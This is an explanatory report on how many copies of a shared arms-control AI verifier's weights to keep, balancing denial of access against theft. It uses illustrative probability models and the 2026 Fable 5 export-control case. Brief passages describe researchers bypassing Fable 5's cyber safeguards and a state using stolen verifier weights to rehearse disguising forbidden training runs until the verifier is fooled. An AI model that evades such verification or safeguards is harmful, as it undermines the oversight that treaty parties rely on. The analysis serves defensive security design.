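# How Many Copies of a Shared AI Verifier's Weights to Keep: Availability Against Theft and Tampering

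## A shared AI verifier, its weights and what counts as a copy

A shared AI verifier is an AI model that rival states have agreed to rely on for findings about compliance. The idea comes from arms control, where the evidence that would settle a dispute is often what a state most wants to hide. A program can examine evidence from a weapons plant or a data centre on a machine whose memory the operators then wipe. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, points out that a human inspector's memory can't be wiped. Harack and colleagues also doubt that a human reader would find much in a very large file that the software tools had missed.

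If a model that settles disputes between rivals is stored in only one place, whoever controls that place can cut the others off. Keeping copies elsewhere weakens that power, but each one gives somebody another chance to steal the model or alter it. How many copies are worth keeping depends on what the model does, what the parties want to protect, and what counts as a copy, which is less obvious than it sounds.

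### Two states and a neutral body

Suppose two rivals, State A and State B, have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, and both accept a neutral body as host for the verifier. Each state declares what its large data centres are doing. If State B suspects that a declaration is false, it files a challenge. State A then sends encrypted records of the disputed computation to a site that the neutral body runs. The verifier processes them there and gives one of a few permitted answers, such as "consistent with the declaration", "inconsistent" or "undetermined". State B sees only this answer, which is due within 72 hours of the challenge.

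The states, the treaty and the deadline are invented. Some deadline is necessary, though, because a finding that arrives after six months can't help a government decide this week whether to keep honouring the agreement.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party between parties who distrust each other. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs and the list of allowed outputs. In one case, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data unsafely. The model gets access to the code and the database, and the system lets through only YES or NO. This case is close to the example above, which has two states instead of a regulator and a business.

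The scheme works only if the model retains nothing from one case to the next, information moves only along paths the parties can check, and the model is trustworthy and good enough at the task. In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues considered these conditions only partly achievable. They also ran a small test in which Gemini-1.5-Flash judged whether given colourings of a thousand random graphs were valid. Its accuracy was 35%. When it accepted a colouring it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. A verifier with these error rates would seldom clear a state that had cheated, but it would also fail to clear most of the states that had kept the rules. The model is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

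### How near the existing proposals come

As far as the published work shows, nobody has built a shared AI verifier. There are designs for the building that would house it, a few sketches of the model itself, and some working software for much less demanding settings.

The closest design for the building is the "neutral mutually verified data center" of Harack and colleagues. Both parties build, maintain and guard it together, preferably on the soil of a state aligned with neither, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The design depends on cryptographic commitments, short strings that each pin down a piece of data without revealing it. State A's data centres would produce commitments while they work. If a question comes up later, State A supplies the data to the neutral site, which checks them against the commitment. If they match, the data are genuine, and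 the agreed tests can run on them, with only the results leaving the site. Since each side would fear a physical raid, each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines without the other's consent. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, but they concede that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they refer to RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights.

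The tests in that data centre could be ordinary software. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose something closer to a verifier that is itself a model. Evaluating another country's AI properly may take repeated experiments with direct access to it, and few governments would let a rival's staff do that. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that the countries jointly build an "evaluations bot", which would do the sensitive work and output only a non-sensitive final result. In November 2024 they rated this as of medium feasibility and one to four years away. They caution that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist jailbreaks (inputs crafted to make a model drop its rules) better than models did at the time.

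*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, from security features inside chips to interviews and whistleblowers. Some of the technical ones need small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides can physically secure, and the paper lists these clusters among the things that still need to be built.

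Working software exists for parties with less at stake. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) claim the first implemented system of this general kind. They run a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change, and add a filter to catch secrets in its output. Its tasks include answering questions about a private document and retrieving a record from a private database. The design assumes that every party trusts the chip manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and does not address side-channel attacks, in which secrets leak through things like timing or power use. Two companies sharing customer records might accept those assumptions, but China is unlikely to accept them from an American chipmaker in a dispute about its own military programmes.

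Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, takes much the same view of current technology. He reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks this approach could be widely used today for commercial models. But industry designed the underlying hardware features for commerce, not to resist a great power. A more complete system needs a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking.

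Much of the other recent work leaves the judging to people. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China each run their own verification effort, so they have no common judge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms and assigns inspections to employees of a verification authority. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what a group of AI computers has done, but a person or a machine must then assess that evidence.

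A deeper doubt is whether rivals would accept a model's findings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They argue that AI has no such instrument yet, and that methods for reading a model's inner workings do not produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Their subject is military AI in general, but the objection applies equally to a verifier, since State B would have to trust a finding from a model that nobody can fully explain.

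Diplomacy is further behind than the engineering. Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after their summit in September 2026, the two countries had agreed to a dialogue due to meet by November. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the countries to set up a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but not comprehensive governance of AI. Neither article shows anyone negotiating over where to keep a shared model.

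### The weights

An AI model of this kind consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The program is seldom the secret part. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Harack and colleagues give a single size range, from gigabytes to petabytes, for the largest files in this field, which are finished models and training data. A single frontier model plausibly takes up terabytes, since a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. Sending that much data out of a guarded building unnoticed would be hard, but it fits on one disk that a person can carry.

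Copying the weights means reading the numbers in one place and writing the same numbers in another, which leaves the original unchanged. This makes backups exact and easy to make, but it also makes theft of the weights unlike any theft arms control has dealt with before. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, so missing uranium shows up as a discrepancy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes registries of AI chips on that model, and the analogy holds because chips are also physical objects that can be counted. A count of the weights after a theft would find all of them present. Recovering a stolen disk would not settle the matter either, because the thief could have kept copies on other disks.

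### Availability, confidentiality and integrity

Computer security has long sorted what can go wrong into three properties, and all three apply here.

**Availability** means that the parties can get an accepted finding from the verifier when they need one, which in the example means within 72 hours. A denial is any act or event that stops a party from using the verifier, such as a fire or a host government locking the gate. Because the finding must be accepted, a copy improves availability only if it runs on hardware and under supervision that the other side recognises. If State A runs a copy in its own ministry, State B has no reason to believe the result.

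**Confidentiality** means that nobody obtains the weights without authorisation. Baker and colleagues use the word more broadly to mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft. Most of the literature concerns the secrets State A has to submit as evidence. The verifier's own weights get less attention, though Harack and colleagues count AI systems among the sensitive tools that the checking side might bring to the data centre.

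**Integrity** means that the weights in use are the ones the parties approved. Remote attestation, which Duddu and He explain, can provide evidence of this. A party sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. It signs the hash together with the random number, using a key locked inside the hardware. The party then checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old reply as a current one. For a verifier, the hash would have to cover the weights as well as the program. Even then, it shows only that these are the approved weights, which may have been bad from the start.

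Availability, secrecy and integrity can each fail while the other two hold. A thief can secretly copy the weights while the verifier keeps running unaltered. Someone who locks the building can cut off access to the weights inside without stealing or changing them.

Confidentiality also has two separate goals, to keep the weights from outsiders such as criminal groups or third countries, and to keep them from State A and State B themselves. A party that held the weights could study them at leisure for blind spots, which is one reason Shumailov and colleagues hesitate to recommend an openly available model. A verifier able to judge frontier AI work would also be a capable model itself, and if one state had helped build it, the weights might reveal some of that state's methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises that kind of exposure as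 a risk of developing verification technology with a rival.

The goal of keeping the weights from the parties largely determines who may be a custodian, meaning anyone who holds a copy of the weights or a share of a key to them. A vault in State A's capital may keep thieves out better than anything the neutral body can afford, but it would give the model to one of the two states that should not have it. The same goal is also hard to reconcile with integrity. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation is impractical, perhaps impossible, unless the parties know the weights, because a hash means little to someone who has never seen the weights it represents. The parties could perhaps examine the model together at the neutral site, record its hash and leave without the file, but this would require a good deal of trust in the site's guards.

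### Four kinds of copy

A *running copy* is held in the memory of machines that are ready to produce findings. One site may hold the same weights on a dozen servers and on the disks they load from. These count as one copy here, because a single seizure or break-in would reach them all.

A *cold copy* is offline and not running. It still counts as a usable copy because its holder can use it without anyone's help, and a thief who takes it has the whole model. It counts towards availability only if it can be running before the deadline, which is 72 hours in the example. Reading two terabytes from an ordinary hard disk at 200 megabytes a second takes just under three hours. Finding enough AI chips, and getting both states to inspect and accept them, could easily take the other 69 hours. A cold copy in a safe with no approved hardware nearby would miss the deadline while carrying nearly all the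 risk of a running copy.

An *encrypted copy* cannot be used without its key, which is kept elsewhere. Neither a thief who takes only the file nor a custodian who has only the file when the challenge arrives can run the verifier. Access then depends on who holds the key, which the parties can also split among several holders with a threshold scheme. Any machine that has both the file and the key holds a usable copy like any other.

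*Temporary copies* are by-products of other work. A transfer between sites may leave the weights on a staging disk, or leave part of them behind after a failed upload. Testing also creates temporary copies. In *TRUCE* (2024), a scheme for testing language models on benchmarks that must stay secret, the owner encrypts the model for a protected environment, which decrypts it and runs the test. That environment's memory holds a readable copy during the test. Temporary copies add nothing to availability, because nobody could use them in a dispute, and a register of official custodians would probably omit them. Every deliberate copy also requires at least one transfer, so a plan for five sites involves more than five places where the weights have at some time existed.

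### The claim under test

The common view is that more copies improve availability but raise the risk of theft, because somebody has to disable every usable copy to deny the parties their finding but has to reach only one to steal the weights. In the example, each site has a 10% chance in any year of being denied to the parties and a 2% chance of suffering a theft. Both figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates. The reasoning also assumes that sites fail independently, which may not be true of two sites under one government or on one power grid.

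Existing proposals give reasons both for more copies and for fewer. In a footnote, Harack and colleagues suggest using several neutral facilities in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to shut one down. Scher and Thiergart prefer to confine a powerful model's weights to "a small number of monitored locations", to keep track of everyone who runs it. Neither passage specifies how many sites to use.

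## Denial of access and copies held in different places and legal systems

More copies improve availability only if each one has to be disabled separately. A fire disables only the copies at one site, but a government order can close every site whose owners or staff are under that government's authority.

### How the parties can lose the verifier

A legal order is probably the easiest way to deny access, since it needs no troops and can take effect the same day. The host country's government can order the neutral body to stop, and so can any government with authority over the company that maintains the software or the people who run the machines. Most custodians will comply with an order before contesting it.

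More copies of the weights don't help if State A formally withdraws from the agreement or just stops answering. In the example, State A supplies the records of the disputed computation, and without them no copy can give State B a finding. The commitments that Harack and colleagues describe would expose a forged record, but they can't reproduce a missing one. About the most the agreement can do is attach a consequence to not responding, for instance by letting State B treat it as a breach once the 72 hours have run out.

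In a seizure, police or soldiers take over the building. The parties lose the site, and if the machines are running, the occupiers may get the weights as well.

Sabotage includes cutting cables, erasing disks and damaging cooling, and insiders can do it as well as outsiders. Harack and colleagues think each side might reserve the right to wipe the machines, and a state with that right could wipe three sites within minutes.

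The rest are accidents, such as floods, power failures and operator mistakes. Accidents don't cluster around disputes, but deliberate denials probably would, because State A has most reason to block a finding when it expects to lose, which is also when State B most needs one. If the example's 10% chance of denial were spread evenly over a year, the chance in any particular 72 hours would be less than 0.1%. In the 72 hours after a serious accusation, the actual chance could be many times higher.

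### If the copies fail independently

Suppose for now that the sites fail independently, which means that the loss of one makes the loss of another no more likely. Let u be the yearly chance that the parties lose a given site, 10% in the example. With two sites, they lose the first in one year out of ten, and in a tenth of those years they lose the second as well, which makes one year in a hundred. A third site divides the figure by ten again. In general:

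chance of losing all n copies = u × u × … × u = u^n

This comes to 10%, 1% and 0.1% for one, two and three copies. The calculation treats a site as unavailable for the rest of the year once it fails. If outages are short, they will rarely overlap, and the true figures are lower.

With three copies, the parties would still have about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of losing at least one site in a given year. So in roughly one year out of four, they would have to rely on fewer sites than planned, and perhaps move a case to another country in the middle of a dispute.

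### Events that disable every copy

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several copies together. Reliability engineers account for such events with a simple method called the beta-factor model, which splits u into two parts. A share b of denials comes from events that hit every copy, and the remaining share, 1 − b, comes from events that hit only one.

The parties can then lose everything in two ways. Either a common event happens, with chance b·u, or each of the n copies fails for a reason of its own, with chance ((1 − b)u)^n. Adding these gives:

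chance of losing all n copies ≈ b·u + ((1 − b)u)^n

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which both events happen, but with numbers this small the error makes no practical difference.

If b and u are both 10%, then b·u is 1%. That term does not depend on the number of copies, so adding copies cannot bring the total below 1%. The table gives the result for several values of b, with u fixed at 10%.

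| Copies | b = 0 (independent) | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

When a tenth of denials hit every copy (b = 0.1), a third copy still helps a little and a fourth hardly at all. If half of denials hit every copy, even the second copy removes less than half of the risk. Two copies with b at 0.01 carry about the same risk (1.08%) as three copies with b at 0.1 (1.07%). The parties may therefore get as much protection from separating two copies more fully as from adding a third, with one fewer target for thieves.

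Estimating b is harder than estimating u. Events that hit every site are rare, so there is little data on them, and designers can easily overlook a link between two sites until it fails. The values of b here are invented, as is the 10%.

### The US order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive about two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to abruptly disable both models for all its customers. The National Law Review (2026) described this as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Neither model had anything to do with treaties, but the case provides a detailed public record of how a single legal order took effect across many hosts.

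Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners. Both had come out three days earlier.

The directive, a letter from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Department also counted access over the internet as an export. A licence would have had to cover a visiting foreign engineer who used Fable 5 from an office in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

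The government acted on a report that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both Sacks's account and that of a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. The two sides disagree about what came before the order, but a custodian with only 90 minutes to comply would not have time to set up an alternative.

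The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company therefore shut out everyone, including Americans.

After the order, business customers lost access to Fable 5 even where they had more than one route to it. At launch, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had offered the model through its own Bedrock service and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operated. AWS then announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout its coding assistant, Copilot. Vercel, which also gives its customers access to AI models, told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*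 that it did not know if or when the model would return. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry evidently lost it too, since Anthropic later named them alongside AWS as platforms where it still had to re-enable access.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so the buildings, power and networks were evidently fine, and access to twice as many data centres would not have helped a customer. AWS, Google and Microsoft are competitors with separate facilities, but they all offered this model by arrangement with Anthropic, which has to obey the US government. In the formula, this is the b·u term.

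Access came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on a letter of 26 June that let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a reseller testing the model on Amazon's service that day. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, customers of the three large clouds regained access soon after Anthropic's own users. The controls had lasted eighteen days, long enough for six consecutive 72-hour deadlines to pass.

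In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). These are fairly reasonable things to ask of an AI company, but for a shared verifier, this is the kind of bargaining over a closed site that worried Harack and colleagues.

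Fable 5 had also changed when it returned. Anthropic had trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. When the classifier blocks one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Coders could accept this, but if a shared verifier returned with a new filter and a different model giving some of its answers, two rival states would have to approve it again before using it.

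### What the order would mean for a copy abroad

The order's legal basis was doubtful, at least for remote access. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights.

This argument does not help anyone who wants to keep a copy of the weights in another country. The same essay accepts that giving a person the weights probably releases technology in the legal sense, and the letter expressly covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States. If the parties plan to send a copy abroad when trouble starts, the order that creates the need may also forbid the transfer. The licence rule also covered re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers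 within a foreign country. On paper, the United States can therefore still claim authority over a copy long after it has left. Whether a foreign custodian would respect that claim depends on what Washington could do to the custodian.

The case raises other concerns for a verifier's users. The Department imposed the licence requirement through a type of confidential letter sent to a single company. Bloomberg published the text four days later, but without a leak State B might learn only that the site had stopped responding. Courts also do not work to a 72-hour deadline. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order on 23 June, eleven days after it took effect, and the Department lifted the controls a week after that. A capable verifier could also face close government scrutiny from the start. Nolan cites an administration official as saying that any future model above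 the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

The case is weak evidence about hosts outside American control, because every host named here is an American company. Nobody knows whether an independent custodian in Switzerland or Brazil, with the weights already on its own machines, would have kept the model running. A verifier would also be in a worse position than Anthropic's model. Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, so the order affected friendly users as well as foreign nationals, which gave the government a reason to end it. A verifier's two main users are easy to tell apart, so a host government could cut off State B and go on serving State A.

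### What distance separates

The usual remedy is geographic distribution, which means keeping copies far apart. Distance alone helps somewhat, since one flood or missile will not reach two countries. But most of the benefit comes from removing things that both sites depend on, and distant sites can still share many of them. For example, an American company's data centres in Frankfurt and Virginia are in different countries and on different power grids, but one order to the company's head office could close both.

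| What differs between two sites | What this protects against | What can still stop both |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Fire, flooding, a raid on one address | A regional blackout |
| Power and networks | Blackouts, cut cables | A faulty update from a shared operator |
| Software operator | One company's mistake, bankruptcy or refusal | An order from a government that both operators obey |
| Legal system | One government's order or seizure | Several governments acting together |
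| Alliance | Joint sanctions or pressure from one bloc | Withheld evidence, or a flaw in the verifier itself |

Separate buildings, power supplies and networks are routine engineering that any large cloud company sells. They protect mainly against accidents and cruder sabotage.

Keeping operators separate is harder than it looks because they can be linked indirectly. The National Law Review advised companies to check whether internal tools, or software that automatically adopts the latest model, were sending requests to Fable 5 without anyone having decided to use it. A verifier's backup site could have a similar hidden link, such as a program that will not start until it has contacted a licensing server in the first country. Both sites could also depend on the same chip manufacturer. If they use signatures from its hardware to prove that they are running the approved weights, the manufacturer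 or its government could undermine the proof at both sites by withdrawing the certificates needed to verify those signatures.

The parties can't remove every dependence the sites share. Each site has to run the same approved weights and program, so an input that crashes the program at one site will probably crash it at all the others.

Keeping copies in different legal systems matters most when the danger is a government order to close sites. In a variation on the example, suppose that each government has a 1% yearly chance of closing every site on its territory, and that each site has a further 9% chance of failing independently. Four copies in one country then leave a 1.01% chance of losing them all, which is 0.01 + 0.09⁴. If two governments decide independently, one copy in each country leaves almost the same chance, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, with half as many copies.

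Allied governments may not act independently. If two host countries share a defence treaty, or one relies heavily on the other's trade, one government may order that access be denied at the other's request. State B would then be little safer with copies in two legal systems than in one. Finding hosts in different blocs is a diplomatic problem, and even if State B accepts a country as independent of the other host, State A may not trust that country to guard the building.

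After the Fable 5 order, some European politicians wanted models and computers under national control. Nolan reports the view of one of them, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. National control would suit a country that needs a service for its own hospitals and companies, but not a shared verifier, whose findings have to convince someone other than the country that controls it.

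### Estonia and Ukraine

Some governments have put copies of essential data under another country's jurisdiction. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important state databases, including the population and land registers, in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. Estonians call it a data embassy. As with a foreign embassy, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian part without permission.

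The arrangement gives Estonia a different building, a different power grid and, to a large extent, a different legal position. Both countries belong to NATO and the European Union, so the copies stay inside one alliance. This is an advantage for Estonia, because the threat it most needs to survive is presumably a Russian attack, and it wants a host that would be on its side. In the verifier example, however, State B has to worry about a host that is on State A's side. Estonia can also decide for itself whether the copy of its land register is genuine, without needing a rival to agree.

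Ukraine moved its data much more hurriedly. Its rules required government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed them in mid-February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Public bodies then copied their records to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe. In June, Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre. Amazon, which carried some of the data out on portable storage devices, put its share at about ten petabytes, which is 5,000 times the size of a two-terabyte verifier.

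Both companies sell cloud storage, so their accounts of how well it worked deserve some caution. But a copy in another country clearly survives a strike on a building in Ukraine. The change in the law mattered as much as the equipment, because without it officials could not lawfully have sent the data abroad. Ukraine's parliament could make that change alone, whereas the parties to a verifier would need each other's consent to send a copy abroad, and perhaps an export licence. They are unlikely to get these once a dispute has begun.

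Ukraine's records became safer from missiles but also more dependent on American companies. That was an easy choice in 2022 because the United States was helping to defend Ukraine. A state that thinks an American order might one day be used against it would want at least one copy with an operator that the US government cannot direct.

### Copies beyond the denier's reach

A count of copies doesn't show who can close each site. Suppose one copy of the weights is held in each of State A, State B, a country allied with State A, and a neutral country. If each copy's loss were independent of the others, the chance of losing all four in a year would be 0.01%.

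Now suppose State B files a challenge and State A wants to prevent a finding. State A closes the site on its own soil and persuades its ally to close another. State B can still run the copy in its own capital, but State A will reject the result. Only the neutral site can produce an accepted finding, and the parties have a 10% chance of losing that site for other reasons. State B's risk of getting no accepted finding in such a year is therefore 10%, a thousand times the figure it got by counting copies.

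Another copy in State A would not lower the 10%. A copy in a second neutral country would bring it down to 1%, as long as State A could not reach both neutral sites and they failed independently. State A has more options with the same four sites. If State B obstructs, it can close only the site on its own soil, and State A can still use the one in the neutral country, and possibly the one in its ally's territory if State B agreed to accept findings from there. Each party therefore has to work out its own availability separately for each government that might want to deny it a finding.

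State A would have legitimate as well as self-serving reasons to reject a finding that State B produced alone. State B might have altered the weights or given the verifier doctored records. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, it might also have run the model twenty times and published the answer it preferred. If State A trusts the chip, remote attestation can show that the weights were unaltered, but not that the records were genuine or that State B ran the model only once.

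State B may not have the records. State A agreed to send its secrets to a sealed machine at a neutral site, and it is unlikely to send them to a ministry in its rival's capital. A verifier there would have to work from whatever State B's intelligence services had collected. The result might help State B's leaders make up their minds, and it might persuade a few friendly governments. But State B would then have the weights, which the agreement was meant to keep from both states.

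The copies most useful to both sides are therefore those at sites that neither can close and both will accept. The two states can agree on such sites much more easily before a dispute than during one. The agreement could name a second and a third site, post inspectors from both states at each, record the same approved hash everywhere, and provide that a finding from the next site on the list counts automatically if the first has not reported for, say, 24 hours. State A could still object to a particular country, but it would have to do so before it knew whether a finding from there would help or hurt it.

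## Theft and the exposure each usable copy adds

A second and a third site protect State B if a host denies it access. But each site also holds the whole model, so a thief who can't get into one can try the others.

### The chance that a thief gets at least one copy

Let t be the chance that someone steals the weights from a given site in a year. In the example it is 2%, which is as invented as the 10% for denial. A site gets through the year without a theft with chance 1 − t, or 98%. If the sites are independent, all n of them get through with chance (1 − t)^n. In the remaining cases a thief has taken at least one copy:

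chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − t)^n

This gives 2% for one copy, 3.96% for two and 5.88% for three. When t is small, the result is close to n × t, so the third copy adds nearly as much risk as the second.

If a verifier's weights were kept at three sites, a thief could steal the complete weights from any one of them, whereas splitting gold among several vaults reduces what a thief can take from each. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts model weights among the assets that make data centres for frontier AI so valuable.

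Theft of the weights is also permanent, whereas a denial ends when the gate reopens. The risk of theft therefore builds up over the verifier's life, and over T years the exponent becomes n × T.

| Copies | Theft within one year | Theft within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 5.88% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 9.61% | 63.6% |

A treaty verifier might stay in service for ten years because both states would have to approve any replacement. Companies rarely keep an AI model in service that long.

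A thief who has the weights needs little else to use them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other requirements. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other is the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which a thief might work out from the weights.

A party that steals a copy can use it to practise evading the verifier. State A could test ways of disguising a forbidden training run, as often as it liked, until the copy classified the records as consistent, and then start the real run. The genuine verifier would still be working normally, but it would probably make the same mistake.

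If the parties discovered the theft, they could retire the model and approve a new one, but that would take time, and a new model from the same developers might well share some of its blind spots. The parties might also never discover the theft. RAND notes that most highly skilled groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone notices.

### Where the formula is too high or too low

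The formula assumes that thefts are independent. Suppose instead that a share b of thefts come from events that expose every copy, such as a flaw in software that all the sites use. The chance of at least one theft is then:

1 − (1 − b·t) × (1 − (1 − b)·t)^n

With b at one half, three copies carry a theft risk of 3.94% instead of 5.88%. A shared weakness harms availability because it can disable every site together, but it lowers the total theft risk because a thief who already has one copy gains nothing from a second. If the parties separate their sites by operator and legal system to guard against denial, they push the theft risk back up towards 5.88%. The lower theft risk is a poor reason to leave a shared flaw in place, because attackers will work harder to find a flaw that opens every site, which raises t.

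The formula also exaggerates the danger from a single attacker who can make only one attempt. That attacker has to pick one site, so adding a second, equally secure site doesn't raise the chance of theft. But each added site does increase the risk from insiders, because it needs its own guards, engineers and managers, any of whom might be open to bribery or blackmail. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If each site had 20 people with access, three sites would have 60.

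On the other hand, the formula could understate the risk because it keeps t fixed as n grows, even though money and experienced security staff are limited. If the parties split one site's budget between two, and each site's yearly chance of theft doubled to 4%, the total yearly risk would be 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, almost four times the risk with one site. A determined state would also look for the weakest site, so using an average t could be misleading.

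### RAND's case for keeping few copies

Much current practice in protecting weights goes back to the RAND study. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at a model's weights, ranging from guessing a password to bribing an employee to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems.

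One of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". A research team may keep a local copy that the security staff don't know about, or someone may forget a file left on a disk after training. RAND's examples come from outside AI. Thieves stole a laptop from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee that held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street that held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. Attackers also stole backups from Uber by getting into a poorly protected set of its databases. Nobody in these cases had to defeat the defences around the main copy.

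RAND then defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep them inside the organisation, with access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Store them only on servers, and monitor copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Manage storage centrally, on dedicated devices |
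| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the storage, and limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store them on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND recommends at SL2 that a company bring all copies of the weights together on a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. It calls this a prerequisite for many other protections, since a company can't guard copies it has lost track of.

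RAND was studying theft, however, and explicitly left availability and integrity out of scope, so a fire that destroyed the only copy would not count as a failure by its standards. At SL5 it recommends putting security well ahead of availability, to the point that engineers should not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. An AI company could tolerate a few days' outage, but in the example, a fault that nobody may repair quickly could use up the whole 72 hours. RAND's advice is therefore good evidence about how to prevent theft, but it doesn't settle how many copies a verifier should have.

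The study doesn't give a value for t either. It scores each attack vector from 1 to 5 by how feasible it is for each class of attacker, usually assuming the target is an average technology company with basic defences. Those scores can't be converted into a yearly chance of theft from a guarded treaty site.

### What the SL5 standard adds

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. The March 2026 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to a billion dollars on one operation.

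Under the draft, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved and signed software. Each enclave occupies a single facility. An organisation may have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for an enclave's narrow outgoing connection must travel on encrypted physical media. The rule does not limit the number of enclaves, but it makes copies harder to create and move, and each additional copy requires another facility built to the same standard.

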